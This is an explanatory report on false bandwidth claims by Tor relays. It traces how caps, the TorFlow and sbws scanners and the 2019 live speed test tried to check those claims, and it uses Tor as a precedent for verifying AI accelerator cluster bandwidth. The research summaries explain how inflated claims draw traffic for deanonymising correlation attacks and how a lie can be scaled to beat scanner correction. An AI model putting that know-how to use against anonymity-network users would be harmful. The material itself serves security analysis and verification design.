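# Inflated bandwidth claims in the Tor network as a precedent for proving accelerator bandwidth

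## How Tor uses bandwidth figures, and why a relay might lie

Tor is an anonymous communication network made up of thousands of relays, which are volunteer-run servers that forward other people's internet traffic. It prevents a website from telling who is visiting it, and an internet provider from telling which sites its customer visits. Tor has more than 4 million users at any given moment, according to *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post on the blog of the nonprofit that develops the software. Relays differ widely in how much traffic they can carry, so Tor sends more users to those that appear to have more bandwidth. It judges bandwidth partly from the relays' own reports. An operator who overstates the figure attracts more traffic than the relay's equipment merits, and can observe that traffic. Tor's developers and outside researchers have tried several ways to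 establish how much a relay can carry, and their experience bears on any attempt to check a bandwidth claim remotely.

### Circuits and the consensus

A user's Tor software, the client, sends traffic along a circuit, a path through three relays called the guard, the middle relay and the exit. While building the circuit, the client agrees a separate key with each relay. It then packs its data into cells of equal size (514 bytes, according to Traudt, Jansen and Johnson (2020), in *FlashFlow*) and encrypts each cell three times, once with each key. Each relay removes one layer of encryption and passes the cell on. The guard can see the addresses of the user and the middle relay, but not the destination. The exit removes the last layer and connects to the destination, which sees the exit's address instead of the user's. If the user's connection to the destination has no encryption of its own,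 the exit can also read the contents.

A guard needs a record of stability and at least 2 Mbit/s of bandwidth, according to *MirageFlow* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues). A client typically keeps the same guard for two to three months. An exit's operator publishes an exit policy stating the addresses and ports to which the relay will forward traffic. Many operators allow no exit traffic because complaints about users' behaviour reach the exit's operator first, so their relays serve only as guards or middle relays.

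Clients choose the exit first, then the guard, then the middle relay. The Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, part of the network's technical specification, lists the rules for most circuits: a client does not use the same relay twice, two relays from the same range of network addresses, or two relays from the same family. A family is a group of relays whose operators declare that they run them together, so the rule does not cover relays that are run together but not declared.

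Every Tor client chooses relays from the same list, a signed document called the consensus. Nine trusted servers, the directory authorities, vote every hour on which relays exist and what properties each has, and publish the result as the consensus. Roger Dingledine, a Tor cofounder who runs one of the nine, acknowledged in a talk at the DEF CON security conference that an attacker who took over a majority of them could start to attack the network, according to Network World's *Tor still runs on altruism*. Some directory authorities also use a bandwidth authority, a service that measures relays and supplies its results to the vote. A new relay receives no user traffic until a majority of the bandwidth authorities have measured it.

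### From weight to probability

Clients need to weight their choice of relays because relays differ so much in capacity. At the start of December 2026, nothingtohide.nl's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, which displays Tor's public data, showed a median capacity of 37 Mbit/s for middle relays and 136 Mbit/s for exits. If clients chose uniformly at random, slow relays would slow down a large share of circuits while much of the fast relays' capacity went unused.

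Tor's consensus gives each relay a consensus weight, which the Tor Project defines as a value based on both the bandwidth the relay itself observed and the bandwidth the authorities measured. The authorities' values for a relay rarely agree, so the consensus uses their low-median, which is the middle value, or the lower of the middle two if the number of values is even (Ritter, 2017, *Have Directory Authorities expose raw bandwidth list files*). Votes of 80, 90, 100 and 400 produce 90, so one wild measurement has little effect.

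A client picks a relay with a probability equal to the relay's weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. Suppose only four relays can serve as exits, and their weights match their real bandwidth. The operator of relay D then raises D's weight to five times its correct value. That multiple is the inflation factor.

| Relay | Deserved weight | Chance of selection | Weight after D's inflation | Chance of selection |
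|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 40 | 28.6% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 30 | 21.4% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 20 | 14.3% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 50 | 35.7% |

D's share grows 3.6 times rather than five because the inflated weight also enlarges the total. A relay with a deserved share *s* and an inflation factor *k* ends up with a share of *ks* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*). For a relay with 0.1% of a large network, the correction hardly matters, because a factor of five brings its share to 0.498%. Every gain comes out of the other relays' shares. Users also get slower connections. If they need 50 units of traffic in total, D now attracts nearly 18 units but can carry only 10.

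The real calculation also multiplies each relay's weight by a position weight, published in the consensus, that depends on the roles the relay can fill and the position the client is choosing for. This lets clients reserve scarce exit bandwidth for the exit position. As a result, one operator's share may differ a good deal from position to position. In mid-October 2026, nothingtohide.nl (2026) listed an operator under the name prsv.ch whose 348 relays held 6.74% of all consensus weight, but 10.81% of the weight in the guard position, 5.19% in the middle and 1.19% at the exit.

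### What a share of the traffic is worth

Tor does not pay its operators, so the reward for inflating a bandwidth figure is seeing more of users' traffic. The most serious threat comes from a party that runs both the guard and the exit of a circuit. That party learns the user's address from the guard and the destination from the exit. Encryption hides the contents of the cells but not their number or timing. If the guard forwards bursts of 40, 3 and 200 cells, and the exit handles bursts of about the same sizes a fraction of a second later, the party can infer that the two relays are on the same circuit and link the user's address to the destination. The middle relay offers little protection against this matching.

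How well the method works depends on what the attacker already knows. Dingledine separated two cases in his talk. In a confirmation attack, the attacker suspects a particular person of visiting a particular site and only has to compare two flows. Without a suspect, the attacker must find matching pairs in a large amount of traffic, which Dingledine called a hard research problem at scale. Controlling a larger share of the relays does not solve this second problem, but it gives the attacker both flows for more circuits.

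The chance that one party runs both the first and last relays in a new circuit is roughly its guard share multiplied by its exit share, so doubling both shares quadruples the chance. The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* described a group known as KAX17, which ran more than 900 relays at its peak. According to Nusenu, the pseudonymous researcher who tracked the group, a user at one point had a 16% chance of entering Tor through one of its guards, a 35% chance of passing through one of its middle relays and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one of its exits. Multiplying the guard and exit figures suggests that the group ran both ends of up to 0.8% of circuits.

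That average understates the danger to some users, because clients keep their guards. About one user in six would have had a KAX17 guard for months, and each new circuit would then have had a 5% chance of ending at a KAX17 exit. After 14 such circuits, the chance that at least one had KAX17 relays at both ends exceeds one half, assuming that both shares hold steady and nothing else excludes the pairing. The family rule would have prevented this if KAX17 had declared its relays as one family, but they carried no contact details. An operator like prsv.ch, which openly declares its large share, is therefore less alarming than its size suggests.

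The Record described a group that built its share by adding servers in bulk, and servers cost money. Sendner and colleagues observe that the various attacks on Tor users all require the attacker to draw as much user traffic as possible while spending as little as possible. Inflating a relay's bandwidth figure serves this aim directly, because it draws more traffic without the attacker paying for more servers.

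A single position can be valuable as well. In October 2026 a researcher found that 333 of Tor's almost 3,000 exits were diverting attempts to log in to remote servers over SSH to 12 machines that recorded passwords, as Infobae reported in *Piratas informáticos secuestraron 333 nodos de salida de la red Tor* (2026). The attackers had broken into other people's relays without inflating any bandwidth figures. A separate analysis, covered by CNews in *Хакеры захватили сотни серверов браузера Tor ради кражи паролей* (2026), counted 377 relays with the suspicious exit policy and put their share of exit bandwidth at 7.46% on the worst day. The analyst warned that a matching configuration does not prove a break-in. The relays' share of SSH traffic was probably higher, since a client chooses only among exits that accept the port it needs.

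A party can also see both ends of a circuit without running relays. *Who Carries Tor?*, a study of the years 2015 to 2025, found that a small number of network operators, the companies and institutions whose cables carry traffic to and from the relays, may be able to observe substantial fractions of the traffic entering and leaving Tor. Accurate bandwidth figures would not prevent this, but they would remove the cheapest way to see both ends for a party that owns no cables and can afford only a few servers.

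### Four quantities that share the name "bandwidth"

Much of the difficulty in checking a relay comes from the fact that "bandwidth" can refer to at least four things.

To spread load sensibly, Tor needs to know each relay's capacity, the highest rate at which it can forward traffic, but this is also the hardest figure to establish. To estimate it in experiments, Traudt and colleagues sent a relay traffic from a growing number of simulated clients and measured the rate at the relay itself. They describe the method as accurate but resource-intensive, and it requires trusting the relay.

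Throughput is the rate at which a relay carries traffic at a given moment. It depends on demand as much as on the machine, so a high-capacity relay that few clients choose has low throughput.

A relay's software records its observed bandwidth, the highest throughput it sustained for any 10 seconds in the last 5 days, and Tor uses this as an estimate of the relay's capacity. The relay's advertised bandwidth is the smaller of that figure and any rate limit the operator has set. Traudt and colleagues list several ways the estimate can be wrong even when every operator is honest. A new relay looks slow because it hasn't forwarded any traffic yet. A relay with little or irregular use may never be busy for 10 seconds at a time. A relay that shares its machine with other programs may record a fast burst while those programs are idle, then be unable to reach that speed again. Their tests on the live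 network suggested that Tor as a whole underestimated its capacity by about 50%.

The fourth quantity is the service that users get. A relay with ample capacity may still slow or drop their traffic, either maliciously or because of some other problem. In November 2026 attackers flooded Tor with requests for new circuits, which exhausted the processors and memory of many relays. TechRadar's *Tor hit by major DDoS attack* reported that most operators were affected and that users found the network slow or unresponsive. 1aeo's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, a second display of Tor's public data, had shown 542 overloaded relays at the beginning of that month, and nothingtohide.nl showed 1,406 a month later. Over the same weeks the total capacity on the two dashboards rose slightly, from 1,290 to 1,338 Gbit/s.

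These quantities can differ widely for a single relay. According to 1aeo's *View Relay "dismal"* (2026), in late May 2026 the relay had a rate limit of 1.26 Gbit/s, but its observed bandwidth, and therefore its advertised bandwidth, was 165.79 Mbit/s. It had transferred 13 TB in a month, an average throughput of about 40 Mbit/s, or half that if the total counts traffic in both directions. The figures don't include the relay's capacity, but if it reported its observed bandwidth honestly, it can probably carry 166 Mbit/s or more. The rate limit is only the maximum its operator would allow, and none of the figures measure the quality of service its users received.

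### The size of the network

At the start of December 2026, nothingtohide.nl counted 10,322 relays, of which 485 were offline. It classed 3,809 as guards (610 Gbit/s), 3,622 as middle relays (301 Gbit/s) and 2,891 as exits (426 Gbit/s). These capacities are based on the relays' own reports. According to its *Traffic* page, the Tor Project also uses relays' reports for its official statistics, and calculates total bandwidth by adding up the figures they send to the directory authorities.

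Tor actually carries much less traffic. Traudt and colleagues put it at about 200 Gbit/s in August 2019, when the network had some 6,500 relays. The December 2026 dashboard gives a total of 5,120 petabytes over five years, an average of about 260 Gbit/s. A month earlier, 1aeo's dashboard had shown a larger five-year total, 5,446 petabytes, so the December total seems to omit relays that have since left the network, and the true average was presumably higher.

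### A similar claim about accelerators

Bandwidth also matters for accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. Many accelerators can work on one large task only if their interconnect, the links and switches that carry data between them, is fast enough. A set of accelerators on one interconnect forms a cluster. When an operator (the prover) tells a distant party (the verifier) how large a cluster is and how fast its links are, the verifier is in a similar position to Tor's directory authorities, because the claim is about equipment that someone else controls and the prover may gain by lying. A company that rents out its cluster would gain by overstating the speed of the links, while a party to an agreement that restricts large clusters would gain by understating it, which a relay operator seeking traffic has no reason to do. This comparison is an inference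 from the structure of the two problems, since the Tor researchers studied relays, not accelerators.

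## Capacity as reported by the relay itself

Tor's oldest estimate of a relay's capacity is the relay's own observed bandwidth, which is its highest throughput over any 10 seconds in the last five days. According to Jansen and Johnson's *On the Accuracy of Tor Bandwidth Estimation*, a relay that has just started has no such history, so it builds four circuits through Tor and sends 125 KiB over each. If that takes no more than 10 seconds, the relay begins with an observed bandwidth of 50 KiB/s, about 0.4 Mbit/s, even if its machine could carry a thousand times as much. After that, the figure rises only when the relay carries more traffic.

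The operator can also set an average rate and a burst size. These control a token bucket, an allowance for traffic that refills at the average rate and holds at most the burst size. Every 18 hours the relay publishes its observed bandwidth and both settings in a server descriptor, the file that describes it to the directory authorities. The average rate is the setting that can keep a relay's advertised bandwidth below its observed bandwidth. No one else needs to have seen the traffic behind these figures, and an operator who alters the software can publish any number.

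In 2006 and 2007 Tor had no measurements to check these reports against. Clients weighted most of their relay choices by advertised bandwidth alone and chose their guards from relays that claimed above-median bandwidth and uptime.

### False reports

In *Locating Hidden Servers* (2006), Øverlier and Syverson used a false report against Tor's hidden services, which are websites and other servers that conceal their network addresses behind Tor circuits. When a visitor asks for a connection, the hidden server builds a circuit to a relay the visitor has picked as a meeting point. An attacker posing as a visitor can make the server build one circuit after another until one starts at a relay the attacker runs, where the attacker can see the server's address.

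The two researchers ran a single relay on the live network, which then had roughly 250 relays. They set it to report a falsely long uptime and the maximum bandwidth so that others would choose it more often. Their client then requested pages from two hidden servers of their own, while the relay compared the timing and direction of cells on its circuits with those of the cells the client had sent and received. In four runs, they found the server's address after 3 to 28 minutes.

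The relay appeared in 5.5% to 6.9% of the circuits, always in one of the first two positions. If the servers had chosen uniformly among 250 relays, it would have filled one of those positions only about 0.8% of the time. Some of that difference may reflect real bandwidth, since an honest fast relay would also have been chosen more often than under uniform selection.

Tor's remedy was to use guards, a fixed set of entry relays. When a hidden server used three guards, the researchers' relay still got into its circuits, but only behind a guard, so the researchers learned the guard's address instead of the server's. The Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* told operators of hidden services to install a test version of the software, shut the service down until the next full release, or pick about half a dozen entry relays by hand. Guards reduced what an attacker could gain from a false report,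 but a relay could still report any bandwidth.

A new Tor client still had to choose its first guards, and it relied on the relays' own claims to do so. In *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor* (2007), Bauer, McCoy and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit this. They built isolated Tor networks on PlanetLab, a testbed of machines around the world, with 40 or 60 honest relays whose bandwidths followed the distribution in the real network. They then added a few malicious relays and had new clients download web pages and files for two hours. Each malicious relay could carry only 20 kilobytes per second (KB/s) but claimed 1.5 megabytes per second (MB/s), or 12 Mbit/s, along with a high uptime. The researchers counted a circuit as compromised if malicious relays held both ends and correctly linked them.

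| Honest relays | Malicious relays | Malicious share of real bandwidth | Malicious share of advertised bandwidth | Circuits compromised | Expected under uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.38% | about 22% | 8.90% | 0.12% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.76% | about 36% | 33.55% | 0.63% |
| 60 | 3 | 0.38% | about 22% | 11.06% | 0.15% |
| 60 | 6 | 0.76% | about 36% | 46.36% | 0.70% |

The advertised shares match the prediction of the formula in the previous section. A group of relays with a deserved share of 0.76% and an inflation factor of 75 ends up with a share of 36.5%.

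Weight alone does not explain the 46.36%, because a party with 36% of the weight at each end should hold both ends of only about 13% of circuits. Several other things helped the attackers. When a malicious relay had no partner at the other end, it dropped the circuit's traffic, which forced the client to build a new circuit and gave the attackers another chance. The false uptime helped the relays qualify as guards, and honest relays turned away new connections when they were full. The expected figure of 0.70% is also flawed, because it assumes that clients ignore bandwidth. If clients had weighted relays by their real bandwidth, six such slow relays would have held both ends of about one circuit in 17,000.

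Relays this slow could still spy on users because the attack did not require them to carry any of the user's data. Bauer and colleagues linked the two ends of a circuit while the client was still building it, using the order and timing of the setup messages. Bauer, McCoy and colleagues (2007) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Anonymous Systems*, that a hijacked dial-up or cable connection would be enough, because Tor required no proof of the bandwidth a relay advertised. At the Tor Project's request, they did not attack the live network, but they confirmed that it passed on a false report from one test relay.

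### The cap on claimed bandwidth

Tor clients already treated any bandwidth claim above a fixed cap as equal to the cap, which limited how much a relay could gain by lying. In December 2005, the Tor Project's code change *load balance a bit better by taking some load off the really fast servers* had lowered the cap from 2 to 1.5 MB/s, exactly what Bauer's malicious relays claimed. The cap still allowed a relay to overstate its bandwidth 75-fold.

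The cap also limited honest relays. In July 2007 Mike Perry, a Tor developer, proposed raising it to 10 MB/s, because several relays could carry close to 5 MB/s and the cap was pushing their load onto slower ones. The fastest, blutmagie, reported 5.6 MB/s, but clients weighted it at little more than a quarter of that. Dingledine replied that a low cap could stop an attacker from registering many relays with absurdly high claimed speeds, which would raise the median and make honest relays lose their guard status. He then checked the code and found that the cap didn't prevent this attack, because the authorities calculated the median from uncapped claims.

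coderman (2007), in *Exit Balancing Patch*, the mailing-list thread where the developers argued this out, brought up a live case. A relay called ghettogear had averaged 210 to 260 KB/s for weeks and then suddenly showed 20.5 MB/s, some 80 to 100 times as much. It later dropped to 6.1 MB/s, which still put it at the top of the list. The cap was affecting only 32 relays at the time, so coderman doubted that raising it would help much.

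In a later message in *Exit Balancing Patch* (2007), Perry argued that a cap did not properly solve any of the problems caused by relays lying about their capacity. He wanted the cap only to rule out absurd claims, and wanted it set well above the capacity of the fastest honest relay. He believed blutmagie's figure because 18 test downloads through it had all succeeded, at an average of 120 KB/s, according to a passage preserved in *Re: Exit Balancing Patch* (2007). The downloads are good evidence that the relay worked, but they ran at about a fiftieth of the speed it claimed.

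The Tor Project (2007) raised the cap to 10 MB/s that August so that fast relays would get more traffic. This let a relay that could carry only 20 KB/s inflate its claim by a factor of up to 500, up from 75. Any single cap would have involved this trade-off, because relays' real capacities differed by a factor of several hundred.

Tor made two other changes in the same period. Bauer and McCoy (2007), in *No more than one server per IP address*, pointed out that an attacker could get around the cap by registering many relays in one place, each claiming the maximum. They proposed a limit on relays per network address, and Mathewson (2007), in *Proposal 109*, announced in July that Tor had adopted one. According to a changelog entry by Dingledine (2007), the authorities also stopped relying on the uptime a relay declared once they had four days of their own data on how long it ran between failures.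 An authority can check uptime just by contacting the relay now and then, but checking bandwidth means sending a lot of traffic, and for the time being Tor went on trusting the relays' bandwidth figures.

*Use median for bw after all, capping is done at the authorit*, a later change to the Tor Project's design documents, moved the cap from the clients to the authorities, with the consensus taking the median of their votes. The median does not protect against a relay's false claim if all the authorities copy it from the same descriptor. In the discussion of *Proposal 160*, one participant suggested that Tor could safely accept large values once the authorities measured bandwidth themselves.

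### Honest relays that report too little

An honest relay's figure is often too low, because the relay can record only the traffic it carried. Dingledine acknowledged in the 2007 thread that Tor did not properly report capacity at the extremes (quoted in Perry, 2007, *Exit Balancing Patch*). A low figure also tends to persist, because it gives the relay a low weight, which brings little traffic and few chances to record anything higher. Jansen and Johnson describe the figure rising slowly, as each small increase in traffic leads to a slightly higher report and then a slightly higher weight.

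Traudt and colleagues estimated the size of the error from 11 years of archived descriptors, covering August 2008 to July 2019. They had no independent record of what each relay could carry, so they used the highest bandwidth it had advertised over some preceding period as a stand-in for its true capacity. They defined the relay capacity error as

relay capacity error = 1 − *A*/*C*

where *A* is the relay's advertised bandwidth at a given hour and *C* is the highest bandwidth it advertised during the period before that hour. Suppose a relay advertises 72 Mbit/s now, and its highest figures were 80 Mbit/s over the past day and 100 Mbit/s over the past year. Its error is 1 − 72/80 = 10% if the period is a day, and 1 − 72/100 = 28% if it is a year.

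The median relay's error, averaged over time, was 7% with a period of one day and 28% with a period of one year. A quarter of relays had an average error of at least 49% on the one-year measure. For the network as a whole, the sum of the advertised bandwidths in the median hour fell short of the total stand-in capacity by 5% on the one-day measure and 36% on the one-year measure. The largest shortfall found was 60%.

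These numbers assume that a relay's true capacity rarely changes and that its observed bandwidth does not exceed that capacity. If an operator lowers the rate limit, the formula counts the drop as an error until the old maximum falls outside the period. The formula also cannot distinguish a false report from a true one. A relay with a history like ghettogear's would show an error of about 99% for a year after its spike, because the formula would treat the spike as its true capacity. Both problems would make the estimated error too high, but Traudt and colleagues had reason to think it was too low.

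The error had shrunk in recent years. They suspected that relays had gained bandwidth faster than users had added traffic, so that many relays did not come near their limits even once in a year. The archive does not record unused capacity, so the only way to find it was to load the relays on purpose.

### The live test of 2019

The researchers set up one machine with a 1 Gbit/s link, running ten modified Tor clients and ten modified relays. They then tested the live network's relays one at a time, in random order. For each target they built ten circuits, each from one of their clients through the target to one of their relays, which sent every cell back the same way. All ten circuits carried test traffic as fast as they could for 20 seconds, long enough for the target to set a new 10-second record. The target needed no special software and forwarded the cells like any others. It reported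 the result in the next descriptor it published.

The test began on 6 August 2019 and took 51 hours. It reached 4,867 relays, while another 2,132 went untested because the circuits timed out. Jansen and Johnson found that the combined capacity estimate of the tested relays rose by 53%, from 360 to 550 Gbit/s, although the machines had not become faster. When the new records dropped out of the five-day window, the network's total fell again.

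Both researchers treat the 550 Gbit/s as a lower bound, because their link could not load any relay beyond 1 Gbit/s and they missed many relays. Tor could not have used all of the extra capacity, however. Exits were the scarcest kind of relay, and their estimated capacity rose by 30 Gbit/s, or 33%, so the network could have carried roughly that much more traffic.

The errors also varied widely between relays. Among the smaller half of the relays, the typical relay's reported capacity did not rise after the test. In the largest quarter, the median relay had underreported the capacity it showed afterwards by 32.5%. Jansen and Johnson ranked the relays by their capacity after the test, which tends to place any relay with a big gain near the top, so the ranking probably exaggerates the difference between large and small relays. Relays that were often offline also underreported more. The quarter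 of relays with the largest gains had a median uptime of 57% over the previous year, compared with 93% for the quarter with the smallest gains.

The unevenness of the errors matters more than their size. If every relay reported half its capacity, each would still receive the right share of traffic. But large relays under-report more than small ones, so small relays receive too much. According to Jansen and Johnson, an attacker can exploit this by running many small relays and keeping them online for weeks, gaining more weight than the cost of their bandwidth should buy. The attacker does not need to falsify any relay's observed bandwidth.

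They also point out that anyone could repeat their speed test on a chosen set of relays. An internet provider might test the relays whose traffic it can already watch, which would raise the bandwidth those relays report and draw more users to them. The provider would not have to run a relay, and the relay operators would not know they were helping. The tested relays would report their bandwidth more accurately than before, but clients would choose them too often because the rest of the network would still be reporting too little.

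A self-report can therefore be wrong through dishonesty or ignorance, and fixing one problem can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. The 2019 test corrected ignorance for a few days, but it relied on relays to report the result. One of Bauer's malicious relays could have carried only 20 KB/s during the 20-second test and still reported 1.5 MB/s. The cap limited lies, but it made Tor underestimate its fastest honest relays even further. To guard against dishonesty, someone other than the relay must measure its capacity, but an outsider who only watched ordinary traffic would underestimate it just as the relay does. A sound estimate needs both an outside observer and enough traffic to fill the relay, as Traudt and colleagues later arranged with FlashFlow. Tor first tried a less demanding method, which multiplied the relay's own figure by a speed that outsiders had measured.

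## Test downloads that adjust the relay's own report: TorFlow and sbws

Mike Perry's TorFlow was Tor's first bandwidth scanner, a program that tests relays for a bandwidth authority. It started in 2011, according to the Tor Project's *How Bandwidth Scanners Monitor The Tor Network*. TorFlow downloaded files through each relay, divided the speed by the network's average, and multiplied the relay's advertised bandwidth by that ratio to get its weight. A relay that tested at half the average speed got a weight of half its advertised bandwidth. In 2018 Tor's developers began work on a replacement, the Simple Bandwidth Scanner (sbws), which is easier to maintain and check. Because sbws still multiplies by the advertised bandwidth, a relay can still gain weight by overstating it.

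### What a test download measures

TorFlow ranked the relays by bandwidth and divided the list into slices of 50. It built two-relay circuits within a slice, downloaded a file from a web server through each circuit, and recorded the speed. Each test needed a second relay because Tor does not allow one-relay circuits (Darir, Borisov and Dullerud, 2022, *DiProber*). Pairing relays of similar bandwidth reduced the chance that a slow relay would limit the speed measured for a fast one.

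The test shares the relay's bandwidth with users, so it usually runs far below the relay's capacity. If a 10 Mbit/s relay has 9 users and a 1,000 Mbit/s relay has 999, all of whom want as much bandwidth as they can get, a test through either relay runs at 1 Mbit/s. Darir and colleagues note that in a perfectly balanced network, the test would run at the same speed through every relay. A fast result means that a relay has few users for its size, but the test doesn't measure the size itself, so TorFlow took that from the relay's own report.

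### The weight formula

Every hour TorFlow combined its measurements. It calculated the average speed of each relay's downloads, then a filtered average of only those downloads that were at least that fast, to remove results that a slow partner had spoiled. It compared both with the corresponding averages for the whole network and kept the larger ratio:

weight = *A* × max(*s*/*S*, *f*/*F*)

Here *A* is the relay's advertised bandwidth, *s* its average speed and *f* its filtered average. *S* and *F* are the means of *s* and *f* over all measured relays. If a relay's three downloads ran at 100, 200 and 600 KB/s, then *s* is 300 KB/s, and *f* is 600 KB/s because only one download reached 300 KB/s. If *S* is 250 KB/s and *F* is 400 KB/s, then *s*/*S* is 1.2 and *f*/*F* is 1.5, so the relay's weight is 1.5 times its advertised bandwidth.

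The Tor Project's *Torflow aggregation and scaling* says that the developers who later had to reproduce this rule worked it out from TorFlow's code. The program used the smaller of the relay's observed bandwidth and its average rate limit as the multiplier, and ignored the burst size, apparently by mistake. The project's longer notes, *Torflow measurements aggregation and scaling*, give the observed bandwidth alone as the multiplier. The difference hardly matters to a dishonest operator, who can publish any value for both.

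### Why a false claim still pays

A relay that can carry 1 MB/s might claim 100 MB/s. The claim attracts extra users, who slow the relay down until TorFlow measures it at one fifth of the network mean. Its weight is then 100 × 1/5 = 20. An honest relay of the same size, measured at the mean, gets a weight of 1. The test has therefore cut the inflation from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. TorFlow would have had to measure the relay at one hundredth of the mean to cancel the inflation completely.

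Darir and colleagues model a busy relay as dividing its capacity equally among the paths through it. In this model, a relay with *k* times the weight it deserves has about *k* times the usual number of users, so its test download runs at 1/*k* of the mean speed. If the relay also claims *L* times its real capacity, the formula gives it *L*/*k* times the weight it deserves. The weight settles when *k* = *L*/*k*, so the correction reduces the inflation from *L* to the square root of *L*, and a relay that claims 100 times its real capacity gets 10 times the weight it deserves.

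The weight can swing before it settles. At a weight of 20, the relay in the example would test at 1/20 of the mean and drop to a weight of 5. With fewer users, it would then test at 1/5 of the mean and return to 20. Averaging many measurements dampens these swings around 10. The operator can make up for the square root by lying more, since a 400-fold claim is no harder to make than a 100-fold one and yields a factor of 20. The model assumes that users stay on slow circuits. If some of them give up, the test runs faster and the same lie gives the relay a higher weight.

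Tor briefly tried a version without this weakness. In late 2011, according to Darir and colleagues, it multiplied each relay's previous weight, instead of its self-report, by the measured ratio. Under the equal-sharing model, a relay with 100 times its deserved weight would test at 1/100 of the mean, and the next calculation would restore the correct weight. When the self-report is the multiplier, each calculation starts again from the inflated figure.

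The new rule did not hold the total weight constant. If two relays have weights of 10 and 90 and test at 0.5 and 1.5 times the mean, their new weights are 5 and 135, and the total rises from 100 to 140. On the live network the weights grew without bound, so Tor went back to the relays' own figures and has used them since 2012. In October 2011, *Move the bw auth spec into the bw auth dir* (Perry, 2011) had placed the scanner's specification with its code. The specification describes a feedback controller that could also respond to the history of a relay's errors and to their rate of change. The Tor Project found that the code's default settings switched off both responses and used the self-report as the controller's input, so the controller gave exactly the same weights as the plain formula.

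TorFlow also limited each relay to 5% of the network's total weight. Unlike the old fixed cap of 10 MB/s, this cap grows with the network, so it spares fast honest relays but limits inflated claims much less. If the weights are on roughly the same scale as the relays' reported total of 1,338 Gbit/s, 5% is about 67 Gbit/s, more than 800 times the old cap. In its notes, the Tor Project also questions whether TorFlow calculated the total correctly when the feedback controller was off.

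Having several bandwidth authorities does not solve the problem either. According to the Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*, the consensus uses measured values for a relay once at least three votes include them. But every scanner multiplies its result by the same self-reported bandwidth, so a relay that overstates its bandwidth a hundredfold inflates all the votes, and taking their low-median cannot remove the inflation.

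### What sbws repaired

By 2018 TorFlow was hard to install and maintain because it relied on software libraries that no one maintained. Also, a relay in one of TorFlow's slow slices had only slow partners, so it tested slowly, received a low weight and stayed in the slow slice. The Tor Project removed the slices from sbws to prevent this.

The new scanner gives priority to relays without recent results, so a relay that has just joined, or has returned after days offline, comes before one that has been online all along. The Tor Project's *How sbws works* sets out the test:

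1. The scanner picks a partner at random from relays with double the consensus weight of the relay under test. If there are none, it lowers the requirement.
2. It builds a two-relay circuit and requests a randomly chosen 16 MiB range of a large file on a web server.
3. If the download takes less than 5 seconds, the scanner discards the result and requests a larger range. If it takes more than 10 seconds, the scanner discards the result and requests a smaller one.
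4. It records the size and duration of each download that falls within those limits, and stops after five downloads or on reaching a limit of 1 GB.

For a relay that gives the test 500 KB/s, downloading the first range would take about 34 seconds. The scanner would discard that result and reduce the range until it reached, say, 4 MB, which takes 8 seconds. A very short download would mostly measure connection startup, and a very long one would use bandwidth that users need.

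The web server's file consists of random data, and the scanner fetches it over an encrypted connection. The Tor Project's *Deploying Simple Bandwidth Scanner* explains that the encryption prevents caches at the exits from supplying the file in place of the server. It calls for a server with at least 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth and estimates the server's traffic at 12 to 15 GB a day. That makes the scanner cheap to run, but a server with only 100 Mbit/s could not fill a 1 Gbit/s relay.

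Since version 2.1.0, released in August 2024, the scanner has tested every relay in the first position of the circuit, always with an exit as the partner, according to the Tor Project's *Changelog* (2025). It previously tried to test exits in the exit position. The test therefore no longer covers an exit's own connections to websites, which its users depend on. In 2023, the developers also gave the scanner the option to upload data instead of downloading it. During an upload, the scanner's own Tor client, rather than the exit, controls how quickly the sending rate rises, so the scanner can detect when the start-up phase has ended.

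The other main improvement was transparency. Each scanner writes its results to a bandwidth file, which the directory authority reads before it votes. In an example from *Simple bandwidth scanner (sbws)* (Traudt and juga, 2018), each line gives a relay's identity and weight, the time of measurement, and the numbers of successful and failed tests. Outsiders could already see the bandwidth values in an authority's vote, but not which file they came from. The Tor Project added the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, to the vote and arranged for a public archive of the files.

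Since version 1.7.0 (July 2023), the files have also included each relay's measured ratios and the network averages, so anyone can check whether a relay's weight follows from its self-report and its test results. This check reveals scanner errors and which relays gained most from their own claims, but not whether those claims are true.

### What sbws kept

Every hour sbws combines its measurements using TorFlow's formula. According to the Tor Project's *How aggregation and scaling works*, any new scanner must use the same scaling, because its values must be comparable with those already in the consensus. This mattered especially during the changeover from TorFlow to sbws. In early 2019 six of the nine directory authorities ran scanners, but only one used sbws. If its weights had been on a different scale, the low-median would have mixed incompatible numbers.

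The developers therefore spent much of their effort imitating TorFlow. At one point they had sbws compare exits only with exits and guards only with guards, then discovered that TorFlow had compared every relay with the whole network, and changed sbws back. In the 2021 progress report *Bandwidth scanner report for the last six months*, juga described tracking down discrepancies between the two programs as the main challenge.

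Before it applies the formula, sbws discards measurements more than 28 days old. Its documentation also requires at least two measurements of a relay within a set period (currently one day), but the Tor Project's *Differences between Torflow and sbws* (2020) described this filter as disabled. If a scanner has results for fewer than 60% of the relays in the consensus, it marks its file as incomplete and should leave the relays out of the vote. After scaling, sbws applies the 5% cap and rounds the weights. The filters protect against old data and broken scanners, but none checks whether the bandwidth a relay reports for itself is plausible.

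An early version of sbws partly restrained self-reports by limiting a relay's new weight according to its previous consensus weight. The limit would have slowed the effect of a sudden false claim, but it also kept new relays and relays returning from an outage from growing. The Tor Project removed it in version 1.3.0, in August 2021. Version 2.0.0, released in May 2024, takes the self-report from the latest descriptor instead of the copy the scanner stored with its measurements, so both real growth and false claims take effect sooner.

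Tor could have dropped the self-report by using linear scaling, which was part of Traudt and juga's 2018 design. It multiplies each measured speed by 7,500 and divides it by the median speed. A false report would then have no effect, but the relays of 10 and 1,000 Mbit/s in the earlier example would receive equal weights because both measured 1 Mbit/s in the test. The 10 Mbit/s relay would soon have far too many users.

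The test alone also cannot identify a fast, idle relay. Tor's current client software limits a single stream to about 11 MB/s, or 88 Mbit/s, so one test stream could not fill the median exit, at 136 Mbit/s, even with no users present. A 1 Gbit/s relay and a 10 Gbit/s relay would both produce results of at most 88 Mbit/s, and the self-report is the only part of the formula that would distinguish them.

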